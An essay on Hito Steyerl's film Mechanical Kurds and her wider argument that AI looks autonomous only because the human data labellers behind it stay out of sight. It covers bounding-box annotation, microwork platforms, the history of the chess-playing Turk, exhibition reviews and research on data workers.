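# Hito Steyerl on the Hidden Data Labour Behind AI

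## Data labelling, microwork and the chess machine with a person inside

Hito Steyerl, born in Munich in 1966, is a German filmmaker, artist and essayist. She studied film and mainly makes essay documentaries that mix interviews, found footage, animation and satire. *How Not to Be Seen* (2013) is a mock instructional video on becoming invisible to cameras. She also writes about images, from "In Defense of the Poor Image" (2009), on the degraded copies that circulate online, to the collection *Medium Hot* (2025), on images and AI. She has worked on AI for almost ten years, according to the curator Antonio Somaini, who interviewed her for Schirn's *3 Questions for Hito Steyerl* (2026). For *The City of Broken Windows* (2018), she filmed people smashing panes of glass so that security software could learn the sound. *Mechanical Kurds* (2025) is a video installation about refugees who labelled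 images for machines. She has also built prototypes of Lossy, an image generator that learns only from Creative Commons and public-domain material. She argues that AI looks autonomous because the people who prepare its data stay out of sight.

### How a model learns from hand-drawn boxes

Much of that preparation consists of describing pictures. Machine vision software detects and classifies what is in images or video. Developers have usually built it by supervised learning, in which they train a model on many examples labelled with the right answers until it can produce such answers for new examples.

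To build software that finds pedestrians in street photographs, for example, developers first collect many thousands of images. People then draw a rectangle as tightly as they can around each pedestrian and pick a name for it from a list. Engineers call the rectangle a bounding box. A computer stores it as four numbers, such as the left edge, top edge, width and height, with a word attached. This work is called annotation, or labelling, and the labelled images are the training data.

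The developers then train the model, which has a very large number of adjustable internal values. It receives an image without the boxes and draws its own, which at first are little better than random. The training program compares them with the boxes people drew, calculates the error, and adjusts the internal values slightly to reduce it. It does this for the whole collection, usually many times. The developers keep some labelled images back to test the model on pictures it has not seen. If the results satisfy them, they use the model on new images, where it draws boxes in a fraction of a second. The labellers do not need to be there or to know that the software is running.

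The scholar Kate Crawford gives a simpler example in an extract in *The World Through AI* (2025), an exhibition dossier from the Paris art centre Jeu de Paume. A developer trains a model to tell apples from oranges using thousands of labelled pictures of both. If all the apples in the training data are red, the model will fail to recognise a green one. Developers call such labelled data "ground truth". Crawford dislikes the phrase because the data is often a jumble of pictures from whatever sources were available online.

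A short calculation shows how literally the labels stand in for the truth. Suppose a worker has drawn a box 80 pixels wide and 160 pixels high around a pedestrian. The model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels further to the right. How good is the model's box?

The usual measure is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together (engineers call it "intersection over union"). The boxes share a strip 60 pixels wide and 160 high, which is 9,600 pixels. Each box on its own has 12,800 pixels. Adding the two gives 25,600, but that counts the shared strip twice, so the total area is 25,600 − 9,600 = 16,000 pixels. The score is:

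9,600 / 16,000 = 0.6

A perfect match would score 1, and two boxes that do not touch would score 0. Many tests count a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5, so this one would pass, but it would fail under a stricter threshold of 0.75.

Now suppose the worker was in a hurry, and the pedestrian really stands 20 pixels to the right, exactly where the model put its box. The score is still 0.6, but it would have been 1 if the model had reproduced the worker's mistake. This is because the calculation compares only the two boxes, not the pedestrian's actual position, and treats the worker's box as correct.

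One carelessly drawn box among thousands does little harm, because careless errors tend to vary and partly cancel out, but consistent errors do not. If the client tells every worker to skip people who are half hidden behind a car, the model will learn to skip them too. This will not lower its test scores, because the labellers skipped the same people in the test images. The labellers therefore set the standard for the model, but they do so under rules written by the client.

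### Microwork

Drawing boxes is slow, and the collections are enormous. ImageNet, a set of photographs from 2009, did much to advance machine vision. Jeu de Paume says that labelling its pictures took tens of thousands of "click workers", and the institution's curators blame this assembly-line method for many of the errors and biases in the data.

Few companies want to employ that many people, especially for a temporary job, so they can use microwork platforms instead. Microwork, or click work, consists of small digital tasks that a platform hands out over the internet and clients pay for individually. Amazon, which ran the best-known platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, told businesses they could break a long manual project into "microtasks" and spread them over a worldwide workforce, available day and night, without the cost of hiring temporary staff. A client with 100,000 street photographs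 might create a task for each one, with an instruction and a price. Many clients send the same picture to several workers and compare the answers, which catches some of the carelessly drawn boxes. The client receives the results as a single file.

Amazon called the clients "requesters". Krystal Kauffman, who took up this work in 2015 when an illness forced her to find a job she could do from home, says they posted surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and even government work. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, and that most of the work paid badly, although a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. Amazon and its supporters have replied that they never meant the platform to provide a full-time job. Kauffman relied on it as one and says she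 had no meaningful choice. Across the industry, Jeu de Paume puts the number of click workers in the millions, most of them in the Global South, with pay that varies by country of residence and often without legal or social protection. Writers on the subject call them ghost workers, meaning people whose labour keeps a seemingly automatic system going but whom its users never see.

The same division into small tasks helps explain how someone can label images for years without finding out what they were for. A worker needs only the picture and the instruction to do the task. The instruction "Draw a box around every person" could come from a maker of cars, shop cameras or weapons. The client may also post the job through a contractor, so that the worker sees only the contractor's name, and a company with an unfinished product has commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Sometimes there may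 be no settled purpose, because labelled images can be sold on or reused years later for something their first owner never had in mind. Kauffman links to an earlier piece about data workers who may have worked with the US military without knowing it. These conditions explain how workers can remain unaware of a purpose, but they don't show whether a particular client hid it.

### The Turk, and who was inside it

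Amazon's platform is named after a fraudulent chess machine. In 1769 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, attended a show of magnetic experiments at the court of Empress Maria Theresa and told her that he could build something more surprising. About six months later he presented a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes and a turban, seated at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It moved the pieces with its left hand and beat most opponents. Kempelen took the Turk, as people came to call it, on a European tour in 1783, and Benjamin Franklin played it in Paris. After Kempelen died in 1804, it passed to Johann Nepomuk Mälzel, a Bavarian showman, who brought it to the United States in 1826. It burned in Philadelphia in 1854.

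A chess player hid in the cabinet. Three years after the fire, Mitchell, whose father had been one of the last owners, gave the first full explanation in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*. The cabinet was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. The player sat on a low seat that slid along greased rails. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the compartments for inspection and held a candle behind them, while the player slid out of whichever part was on view. Thin pieces of brass looked like clockwork but did nothing. The bottom drawer was shorter than it looked, which left room behind it for the player's legs.

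With the doors closed, the player followed the game from beneath the board. A small iron disk hung under each square, and magnets in the opponent's pieces held the disks up. When the opponent moved a piece, the disk under its old square dropped and swung, and the disk under its new square rose. The player copied the move onto a pegged board in front of him, chose his reply, and carried it out with a pantograph, a linkage that transmitted his hand movements to the Turk's arm, while noisy wheels covered the sound.

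MAK, the Museum of Applied Arts in Vienna, showed *Mechanical Kurds* in 2025. Its press release, *Der Menschheit ist die Kugel bei einem Ohr hinein* (2025), gives a different version of the chess machine story, in which the person inside is a dwarf.

That version is nearly as old as the machine. In 1784 the French writer Henri Decremps had a fictional inventor, a thinly disguised Kempelen, attribute a similar automaton's play to a dwarf who was a famous chess player. Others suspected a child, and Sports Illustrated's *Its Your Move Clank Whirr Mister Turk* (1972) adds a legless man. The people who proposed these theories had watched the doors open and could not see where an adult would fit. In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, Willis (1821) worked out how a player of ordinary size could fit by changing position as the exhibitor opened one door after another. He was right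 about the player's size, though he got some details wrong, such as having the player look out through the figure's waistcoat.

Mälzel's best operator, William Schlumberger, stood over six feet tall, according to Mitchell. Nobody knows who played for Kempelen on tour, and Mitchell supposed that the first operator was a small man who lay behind the drawer. George Allen, a professor in Philadelphia who had known Mälzel, objected to this in 1859, in a footnote that Evans (1939) quotes at length in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton*. By Allen's account, the mistake went back to a 1789 pamphlet by Joseph Friedrich von Racknitz, who had built his own chess machine to show that a concealed person could work one. Racknitz hid his player behind the drawer, where only a very short person would fit. The elder Mitchell could not read German and took the drawings for pictures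 of Kempelen's machine. Allen saw "not the slightest foundation" for the idea that Kempelen had needed a dwarf. Kempelen may still have used a short man at some early performance, since the operator's name is lost. But MAK states as fact what began as a guess, and the claim is wrong for Schlumberger, whose height is on record.

MAK's dwarf also has a literary source. The museum cites the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who opened *On the Concept of History* (1940) with a puppet in Turkish dress, a system of mirrors that makes the table look empty, and a dwarf who guides the puppet's hand. Benjamin retold the story as hearsay and used it as an allegory. The puppet is historical materialism, the Marxist theory of history, which seems to win every game unaided but wins because of theology, the dwarf that has to stay out of sight. Mitchell describes the cabinet in detail, including its green baize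 lining, but mentions no mirrors.

These details matter little to Benjamin's allegory. They matter more when the chess machine becomes a picture of labour, as it does in Steyerl's work, because they show that the player was an employee rather than the curiosity of legend. Schlumberger was a chess expert from Alsace who was making a precarious living in Paris when Mälzel hired him. He was a tall man, hidden by the cabinet. He also worked as Mälzel's secretary and clerk, and he died of yellow fever on tour in Havana in 1838.

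### Amazon borrows the name

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 under the slogan "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Clients, at least, were in on the joke, since they knew they were paying people. Typical early tasks included solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots and judging the sentiment of a sentence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026). Krista Pawloski, who wrote In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, took her first job on the platform in 2008, while on maternity leave. The Decoder reports that Amazon tried to reposition the service in 2018 as an annotation tool for AI training.

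Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, two months after it stopped accepting new clients. Amazon gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which notes that AI systems now do some of the simple data tasks that clients once needed people for. Steyerl's title refers to both the chess machine and the platform, according to *Mechanical Kurds*, her gallery Esther Schipper's page on the work.

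## Mechanical Kurds: what the film shows and how it was made

Steyerl told Schirn in June 2026 that she first heard about microwork in refugee camps during the pandemic. She said the World Bank was promoting it heavily across the Middle East and North Africa, especially for Palestine, and she knew that people in the Kurdish part of northern Iraq were doing it too. Her producer took a long time to find any of them, and then a war, which she does not name, disrupted the filming. By the time her crew recorded the workers, they had lost their jobs. Steyerl attributes this to autocaptioning, in which a model describes images instead of a person.

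So the workers in the film are remembering a job that no longer existed. What they say is the main evidence of how the work was done. One sequence also illustrates how they tagged images, according to *Hito Steyerl at the MAK* (2025), an article by LBBW, the German bank that lent the Vienna museum another of her works.

The drones in the film also come from what Steyerl saw in the region. In *Hito Steyerl*, an interview for the magazine Spike, Yalcinkaya asked her how AI was changing weapons. Steyerl said she had seen its effects herself in South Kurdistan, a Kurdish name for the area, and mentioned drone development and the targeted killing of critical journalists. The film includes a journalist who, by her account, barely survived a Turkish drone strike.

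### Two commissioners, six cities

The Jeu de Paume in Paris and the New Museum in New York commissioned the film, according to *Hito Steyerl. Mechanical Kurds* (2026), a web page by MACRO, the Rome museum that later showed it. Before the Paris opening, Jeu de Paume described it as a work about the politics of AI models that detect, recognise, classify and predict. In its press kit, the museum associated click work with other exhibits, including Agnieszka Kurant's *Aggregated Ghost*. Kurant asked 10,000 workers for self-portraits and merged them into one image, and the workers receive part of the proceeds when it sells, according to Andrighetto's *L'IA al Jeu de Paume* (2025). After the show opened, reviewers interpreted Steyerl's film as being about labour too.

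| City | Venue | Exhibition | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Jeu de Paume | *The World Through AI* | 11 April to 21 September 2025 |
| Vienna | MAK | *Humanity Had the Bullet Go In Through One Ear and Out Through the Other* | 25 June 2025 to 12 April 2026 |
| Sydney | Museum of Contemporary Art Australia | *Data Dreams* | 21 November 2025 to 27 April 2026 |
| New York | New Museum | *New Humans* | 21 March to August 2026 |
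| Rome | MACRO | *Mechanical Kurds* | 29 April to 30 August 2026 |
| Frankfurt | Schirn | *The World Through AI* | 11 June to 20 September 2026 |

The Sydney dates come from ArtsHub's *Data Dreams* (2025). ArtAsiaPacific's *Who Gets to Be Human?* (2026) gives 30 August as the last day in New York, while Ginsberg's *Me robot, you humane?* (2026) gives 9 August. The Vienna exhibition ran three months past the closing date that Steyerl's gallery, Esther Schipper, first announced.

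### From the camp to the generated square

The film opens with a woman's voice singing in Kurdish as a computer model of the chess machine floats into view, according to *Up Close*, ArtAsiaPacific's short profile of Steyerl. MAK explains that Steyerl has put a Kurdish woman inside the machine and turned the chess game into a war. The board is a landscape made from drone photographs of refugee camps, whose streets and buildings form a grid.

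The film then shows aerial footage of a real camp, which MACRO identifies as Domiz, in Iraqi Kurdistan. Steyerl told Yalcinkaya that camera drones come partly from her own world of do-it-yourself video, and that others have since repurposed them for "aerial terror".

Viewers then hear the workers talk about the job in voice-over and see one of them on a Zoom call, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *New Humans* (2026). The workers labelled streets, vehicles, objects and people, but nobody told them where the streets were. They didn't need to know the location to draw a correct box around a car, but they guessed at it. Lloyd (2026), in *Hito Steyerl*, a review of the Vienna exhibition, lists their guesses as the United States, Switzerland, China and Germany, and describes an almost wistful passage in which some of them wonder what the work was for.

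Steyerl also shows the boxes outside the labelling software. FAD Magazine's *Hito Steyerl*, by a reviewer who used to consult for the self-driving car company Waymo, describes the camera moving down a street where three-dimensional boxes enclose people and vehicles. Developers of self-driving cars use boxes like these because the software has to work out how far away a pedestrian is. A solid box usually takes seven numbers instead of the four for a flat box: three for the position of its centre, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. One box in the street contains a woman singing. ArtAsiaPacific's New York reviewer quotes a line sung by a Kurdish woman in the film: "And the world is boxed, with many colors."

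The film ends up in an imaginary city square that Steyerl made with generative AI. It has an oversized streetlamp and, as Lloyd puts it, something like a steampunk version of Berlin's television tower. Golf buggies race around the square. ArtAsiaPacific describes a vehicle that keeps changing shape, which people in the film variously call a self-driving motorcycle and an Indian tuk-tuk. Its passengers dance, fight and finally float into the air. A still in UTS's *How does AI impact the way we understand our own dreaming* (2025) shows three men around a neon-lit car, with the subtitle "Trapped in the AI's dream, Narin we dance".

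A drone appears and the vehicle explodes. The film cuts to the journalist, who describes an attack on the car he was travelling in. "Inside the car it all became dark and fire," he says, as quoted in FAD Magazine. Lloyd writes that the strike killed the two other passengers, and found the change of tone "immense and devastating".

### What the viewer can believe

The film moves gradually from filmed to generated pictures, and ArtsHub's critic enjoyed the "slippage" between the real and the constructed. But a viewer who has just watched a tuk-tuk melt into something else has good reason to doubt the next picture, which may be real. Three reviews suggest that this happens, because they give different accounts of the same few minutes, although the writers may have had different shots in mind. ArtAsiaPacific's critic saw the generated scene give way to archival footage of a drone strike. Lloyd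 describes an explosion in the generated square and then the journalist, with no archival footage in between. LBBW's writer places the attack in a refugee camp that a group of visitors is touring by auto rickshaw.

MACRO calls Steyerl's method "documentary fiction", a term from the philosopher Jacques Rancière. The method suits her subject because machine vision also turns streets into something artificial. Its drawback is that, after the golf buggies, nobody could establish from the pictures alone that a strike took place. The film has to rely on the journalist's testimony, and whether viewers believe it will depend on whether they trust him.

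Public Seminar (2026) saw the use of generative AI to criticise AI, which might look inconsistent, as a strength and as part of one of the New York exhibition's main ideas, that artists can turn a tool against itself. Steyerl's defence is more guarded. She asked Yalcinkaya why artists shouldn't use language models when they have successfully used toilets. For now she accepts such work if it opposes the hype, the arms race and authoritarian uses of the technology, but she would not predict how it will look in ten years. She also thinks it is very hard for anyone to completely avoid being implicated.

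### Golf carts and coloured frames

In Vienna, visitors watched from the same kind of vehicle they saw on screen. Lloyd and FAD Magazine call the vehicles golf buggies or golf carts, and LBBW calls them auto rickshaws. Two of them faced a large screen between two box-shaped frames. LBBW compares this arrangement to a CAVE, a room that surrounds a person with projections to create a virtual world. Visitors were, in effect, sitting in the drone's target, though they would not have known this until the explosion.

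Other museums made more use of the boxes. In Sydney, a double-sided projection stood among brightly coloured metal forms that also served as seats. In New York, pink and yellow frames surrounded the screen and each bench. An installation photograph from the Schirn shows coloured frames in front of the projection.

Critics read the frames differently. Warren Neidich, who reviewed the Paris show for the French magazine Zérodeux, took them to mean that everyone is a digital worker, knowingly or not. The Brooklyn Rail's critic thought they closed the distance between a New York museum and a refugee camp. ArtAsiaPacific's critic thought they subjected visitors to the same classification as the people in the film. This last reading fits the frames best, because a labeller draws a box around someone else from the outside, and a visitor sitting inside one is in the position of the pedestrian being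 labelled.

### Twelve refugees or three voices

The published accounts disagree about who the workers were. According to MAK's press release, Steyerl interviewed twelve refugees "from Iraq". MACRO refers to the voices of three Kurdish-Syrian refugees, and LBBW refers to Syrians stranded in camps in northern Iraq. Grespi and Malaspina (2025), who reviewed the Paris exhibition in the journal Cinéma & Cie, mention one Kurdish person.

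The two museums' numbers would be compatible if Steyerl interviewed twelve people and used three, but neither museum says that she did. Their accounts of the workers' origin are harder to reconcile. In international law, a refugee is someone outside their own country, so an Iraqi in a camp in Iraq would normally count as internally displaced. MAK may have meant refugees living in Iraq, but it did not write that.

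Accounts also differ on what images the workers processed and what they were for. MAK says the workers processed military camera footage. Lloyd says the same, but he may have relied on the press release, since he was reviewing MAK's exhibition and also repeats the museum's story of the dwarf in the chess machine. Ginsberg writes that drones had taken the pictures. FAD Magazine's reviewer says the workers tagged images for self-driving cars, but also mentions instructions such as "identify shampoo containers", which sounds more like software for a shop or a warehouse. According to The Brooklyn Rail, the work was for both self-driving cars and drones.

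One person could have done all of these jobs over several months. But people who wonder whether a street is in Switzerland are more likely to be looking at ordinary traffic footage than at military footage. Steyerl's statement to Schirn is narrower than MAK's. She said that the machine vision the workers helped to develop ended up in drones "among many other things", which is about the software and leaves open where the pictures came from.

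MAK describes the employers only as international firms. Ginsberg says the work was done on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Aperture (2026) says the refugees classified images "for Amazon". MACRO mentions Amazon only to explain the title, and Steyerl did not mention the company when she told Schirn how the film came about. The likeliest explanation is that the two critics mistook the pun in the title for a fact about the workers' employer.

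The accounts also differ on whether the annotation work continues. ArtAsiaPacific's profile of Steyerl says in the present tense that displaced Kurds make a living from it. So does Schirn Kunsthalle Frankfurt's *Bald in der Schirn The World Through AI* (2026), although the same institution published the interview in which Steyerl said that the jobs had ended. LBBW overstates the change by claiming that AI can now develop without human support, when Steyerl said only that machines could caption images.

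The accounts also differ on the drones. MACRO states that "these same workers" become targets of automated drones. According to the Schirn's exhibition text, the drones "may eventually" be used against the Kurdish population, and Andrighetto writes of a risk. The person who describes a strike in the film is a journalist, and none of these accounts identifies him as a labeller.

### The robots of 2016

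MAK showed the film beside *Hell Yeah We Fuck Die* (2016), an installation in which Steyerl had already paired robotics with war in Kurdish towns. Its title consists of the five most common words in English-language song titles of the 2010s, according to the music magazine Billboard. The words appear as huge illuminated letters that double as benches, in a setting that resembles both a gym circuit and a military obstacle course.

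The main video, on three screens, is a montage of robot tests. Steyerl gathered the footage from the internet, according to Cornelia's *Hito Steyerl, Hell Yeah We Fuck Die*. To test their balance, researchers kick and shove machines intended for rescue work in disaster zones. The footage is uncomfortable to watch, and FAD Magazine's critic was struck by how strongly people react to violence against something that cannot feel it.

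The second video, *Robots Today*, plays on a single monitor nearby. Steyerl filmed in Diyarbakır and Cizre, Kurdish towns in south-eastern Turkey, after the street fighting of 2015 and 2016. Cats climb over the rubble. The film also tells the story of Ismail al-Jazari, an engineer from Cizre who described his machines, including automata, in a book of 1205. A child asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, who destroyed this city, and Siri replies that it is not sure it understands the question. FAD Magazine's reviewer assumed the work was new and was surprised to learn it was almost ten years old.

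Steyerl also has a personal connection to the conflict through her friend Andrea Wolf, who died in the Kurdish part of Turkey while fighting for the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

The two installations look similar in method, but only *Mechanical Kurds* makes a causal claim. In 2016 Steyerl put laboratory robots next to the ruined town of Cizre and left viewers to make the connection, an approach that Lloyd calls "suggestive rather than insistent". That work doesn't require viewers to believe that those robots destroyed the town. *Mechanical Kurds* presents a chain of cause and effect, from a refugee's labels to a model to a drone over the same region, and any link in it could be wrong. Steyerl had tried something similar in her 2013 lecture *Is the Museum a Battlefield?*, which traced the origin of a bullet to show how war, industry and museums are connected.

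### Reception

Critics have liked the film. FAD Magazine gave the Vienna exhibition five out of five. Public Seminar called the work the most notable exception in a New York show with surprisingly little about AI. dadadrummer's newsletter essay *Water World* counted it among the exhibition's highlights, and Aperture's critic described it as part of a new form of "artistic muckraking".

Two reviewers used *Mechanical Kurds* to criticise the exhibition that included it. ArtReview's *The Robots Were Never the Problem* objects to the curator's habit of writing "we humans", as if everyone had dreamed of intelligent machines and were equally responsible for them. Its critic offers the film as a counterexample because it shows how unevenly people share in the technology. ArtAsiaPacific's critic found the film one of the most compelling works on view and thought it drew attention to the museum's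 own uneven treatment of Asian artists.

Unlike *Mechanical Kurds*, one of Steyerl's earlier works received an unfavourable review. In 2019 she showed *Drill*, a 21-minute, three-screen video about gun violence, at the Park Avenue Armory in New York. Hyperallergic's *Hito Steyerl's Indictment of the Park Avenue Armory's Ties to Gun Violence* concluded that it missed its mark, but called her a crucial voice in cultural criticism. Most reviewers of *Mechanical Kurds* gave it a paragraph or two in a report on a very large exhibition, and none of those named here asked which company had hired the workers or how anyone knew that their labels had reached a drone.

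## Steyerl's argument that AI only appears autonomous

Steyerl makes her case through images, jokes and asides, in a film, a book of essays and many interviews. She has not set it out as a list of premises, so what follows is a reconstruction:

1. AI systems depend on human work.
2. The companies that make and sell these systems hide that work.
3. Hiding it makes it easier to impose poor terms on the workers.
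4. So people who call the machines autonomous are wrong about who acts and about who should be paid.

In *Medium Hot*, Steyerl argues both that AI depends on human labour and that this dependence is hidden. Smith-Laing (2025) quotes her in *Can art survive the AI juggernaut?* as saying that image generators seem to work by "unmediated magic", when their pictures come from "massive exploitation and expropriation at the level of production". She told Yalcinkaya that large corporations promote AI's "magical vibe" to sell their products. That remark was about mystique in general, so it is better evidence that companies like the mystery than that they conceal particular people.

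The sociologist Antonio Casilli has more direct evidence from his research group's interviews with over 4,000 data workers in more than 30 countries. In Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are "the Secret Ingredient"*, broadcast in August 2026, he called them "purposely hidden". He explained that companies make them sign confidentiality agreements to protect unreleased products and keep the workers out of sight. Companies also worry that workers who compare notes will coordinate their answers and bias the data. Casilli thinks the agreements also stop workers from recognising their common interests. At least some of the hiding is therefore a side effect of ordinary commercial secrecy.

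The claim about poor terms has the least support in Steyerl's own words. She comes closest in telling Schirn that the more precarious people's lives are, the more opportunities capital has to profit from them through AI. But that remark is about insecurity, which can keep pay low even when the labour isn't hidden. Amazon Mechanical Turk openly told its clients that people did the work, and most of it still paid badly.

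Casilli does see a link between secrecy and bad pay. In *The More AI Progresses, the Greater the Need for Human Labor* (2024), he compares click workers with delivery riders, who have won more, partly because everyone sees them in the street. If 700 click workers marched through a city, he says, few people would understand what their job was, and confidentiality clauses often stop them from explaining it. So companies can pay badly without secrecy, but secrecy makes bad pay harder to fight. This weaker claim is enough for Steyerl's argument.

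Even so, AI's dependence on people's work doesn't by itself determine what they should earn. A self-driving car also depends on the people who made its tyres, but few people think they are owed a share of every fare. Steyerl clearly believes that those whose work goes into AI should share in the gains, but that is a view about fairness, which she has to defend separately.

### The player who has gone home

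The chess machine illustrates this argument vividly, but it is inaccurate in one important way. William Schlumberger chose every move the Turk made while he was inside it, so the game would have stopped if he had fallen asleep. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians finishes the job before the software is in use, and the software keeps working if that person resigns, falls ill or loses the job.

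Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it runs without a person steering it. A model can meet that definition even if everything it does comes from human work. Steyerl's argument is about where the model's abilities came from, and it gives no reason to think that somebody is secretly operating the machine.

Sometimes, though, a person is doing the work that the AI appears to do. Casilli divides the human labour behind AI into three kinds: preparing data, checking results, and imitating the AI. His example of imitation is Google Duplex, a voice assistant from 2018 that phoned businesses to make bookings. By his account, people made or helped with about 40 per cent of the calls. He says a company may find it cheaper to keep a hidden worker than to finish the software. In such cases the comparison with the Turk is exact. Checking falls between preparation and imitation, as when workers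 compare a voice assistant's transcript with the recording.

The workers in *Mechanical Kurds* prepared data, so a music box would be a closer comparison. Somebody sets the pins in the cylinder, and the box then plays without them. But a music box only repeats its tune, while a trained model is autonomous to the extent that it can draw bounding boxes in street scenes no labeller has seen.

The comparison still holds in that both audiences make the same mistake. Spectators credited the Turk with Schlumberger's skill, and users credit a model with abilities it acquired from labelled examples. In both cases the person selling the performance gains from the mistake. Labellers, however, are in a weaker position than the chess player, who could have stopped the show at any time. If they strike after handing over their work, they can delay the next model, but not the one that already has their labels.

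### Pictures that nobody was hired to describe

The dismissal of the workers in the film raises a harder problem for Steyerl's argument, because if a model can describe images, AI may have needed human labellers only for a while.

The image collection LAION-5B seems to support the idea that AI is autonomous. In *Another Bullshit Night in Slop City*, a review of *Medium Hot*, Harrison (2025) reports that the collection contains 5.85 billion images, compared with about 14 million in ImageNet, and that its makers assembled it automatically. Programs gathered pictures and their accompanying text from the web, and a model removed pairs that did not seem to match.

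Nobody could easily have done this by hand. If a person needed ten seconds to describe each picture, describing all 5.85 billion would take 16.25 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 8,125 years of work for one person.

People wrote the captions for shoppers, search engines or blind readers. Harrison mentions 155 million images from Pinterest and 140 million from the shopping platform Shopify. LAION-5B therefore still depends on human work, but the people who did it never took a job in AI and mostly don't know that they contributed. Unlike a labeller, a photographer whose pictures are in the collection has no employer to ask for better pay.

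Because the collection was built without labellers, nobody looked at the pictures. It turned out to include more than 1,000 images classified as child sexual abuse material, and its makers took it offline in December 2023.

Casilli rejects the idea that the need for labellers is temporary. He argued in 2024 that AI systems cannot train or test themselves, so more AI would require more human labour. He told Arets, in *The myth of automation*, that AI "is and will remain dependent on human labour".

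His view and Steyerl's story are compatible, because workers in one camp can lose their jobs while the industry overall is hiring. The total amount of human work is the number of items that need labelling multiplied by the time people spend on each. *Annotating with care, for care* (He, 2026) mentions a tool from the outsourcing company Sama that is supposed to cut human effort by 80 per cent. If it does, a company would have to label more than five times as many items before it needed more people.

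Whether it is hiring more than it fires is hard to establish. Casilli estimates that there were probably 160 million data workers in 2021 and says the number has grown since. The World Bank's estimate runs from roughly 150 million to 430 million, but it covers all online gig work, and Casilli is "a bit suspicious" of it. Some of the growth may come from better counting. None of these figures measures the share of labels people still make, which one would need to know to settle the matter.

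### Who still does the work, and for what

The evidence about who the workers are is better. Guanqin He's *Annotating with care, for care* studies annotators in a rural county in north-western China, where over 70 per cent are women from nearby villages. One of them, Zhang Na, was labelling satellite data for a self-driving project when she recognised a road sign a few minutes from her home. She told Guanqin He that wrong information could send someone down an impassable road. Other annotators in the county label pornographic audio so that models can filter it out. One had to do this while pregnant and became physically sick.

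AFP's report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), also links labellers to both self-driving cars and chatbots. Yang's *An AI job boom?* (August 2026) describes companies passing the tasks that machines do badly to marginalised workers around the world. Such conditions also exist in rich countries. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks among the problems of data workers in the United States.

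A newer group consists of professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that many of the people doing this work have lost a job or cannot find enough work, and mentions laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Journalists do it too. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one who worked for Meta said that "AI would be the car and humans would be the fuel".

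*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. She then found a job through Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, composed ideal answers, and listed in detail what made an answer ideal. Her managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started.

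Katya was paid well and enjoyed the work. Otherwise, her job resembled the one in Steyerl's film because she did not know whom she was working for and had no security.

The same article explains why companies want such people. A computer can automatically check whether code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies pay professionals to write a checklist for grading the model's answers. Casilli's statement that AI cannot train or test itself is therefore too strong, since for code it partly can. Human work persists where a computer cannot independently tell a good answer from a bad one. Even there, a company can use one checklist to grade any number of answers, so a professional may also finish the job long before the model is in use.

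Casilli thinks these professionals get too much attention. In *Behind every algorithm*, he says that specialists are a small minority, that AI companies publicise them to impress investors, and that most data workers still do poorly paid piecework. Mercor's 30,000 is far smaller than his 160 million, though a weekly count at one company is not really comparable with a worldwide estimate.

### The mean image

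*Medium Hot* extends the argument from labellers to everyone who has put a picture online. Harrison calls the book's backbone "Mean Images", an essay first published in New Left Review in 2023. By Harrison's account, Steyerl found photographs of herself in LAION-5B, then asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on that collection, for "an image of hito steyerl". It produced a gaunt, creased face with skin like silicone.

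Steyerl calls an AI-generated picture a "mean image". "Mean" is a statistical term for an average, and it also means nasty, stingy or poor. She argues that the generator blends millions of other people's pictures and tends towards whatever is most common among them. She told Greven, in *Sehr grobe Instrumente*, that the results are really data visualisations.

"Typical" would be more accurate than "average" for the pictures a generator like this produces. Developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a model to remove it, so that the model can start from pure noise and work towards a picture that fits a new caption. It does not average the pictures themselves. If half the portraits in a collection faced left and half faced right, their average would be a blur with two noses, whereas a generator usually picks one direction and draws a plausible face. Steyerl's main point, that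 the picture comes from other people's pictures, holds either way.

Harrison also quotes Steyerl's stronger claim that this method rules out capturing anything "not yet already known". This is right about evidence, because a generator cannot document an event that nobody recorded. It is less convincing about invention, because her own film contains a vehicle, part motorcycle and part tuk-tuk, that nobody ever photographed.

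Another essay starts from the Janus problem, a fault in which software that makes three-dimensional objects from text gives an animal several faces. Smith-Laing reports that Steyerl moves from these ghostly extra faces to ghost workers, including Syrian refugees in Germany who filtered violent images, and suggests that the faces may be portraits of them. The software shapes an object by checking views of it against an image generator, which tends to favour a face on every side because people mostly photograph animals from the front. Steyerl's idea would therefore be wrong as an explanation, but she offers it as a haunting. It works as a metaphor because the fault does reveal something about the people behind the data, namely where photographers tend to stand.

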